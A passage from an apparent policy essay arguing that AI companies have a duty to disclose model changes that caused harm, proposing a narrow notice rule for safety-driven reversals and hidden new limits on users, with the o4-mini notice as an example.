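which means that q must be above one third. Fines for hiding a fault would lower that figure. The duty should therefore begin when a company finds that a change has done harm, whether or not it has reversed the change yet.

Companies also change their models constantly, and if they had to publish a notice about every edited prompt, people would miss the important ones. A narrower duty to disclose could cover changes that a company reverses for safety reasons and new limits that users can't see. These notices could be short. OpenAI's notice about o4-mini would have been much more useful with one more sentence on the kind of content flagged.
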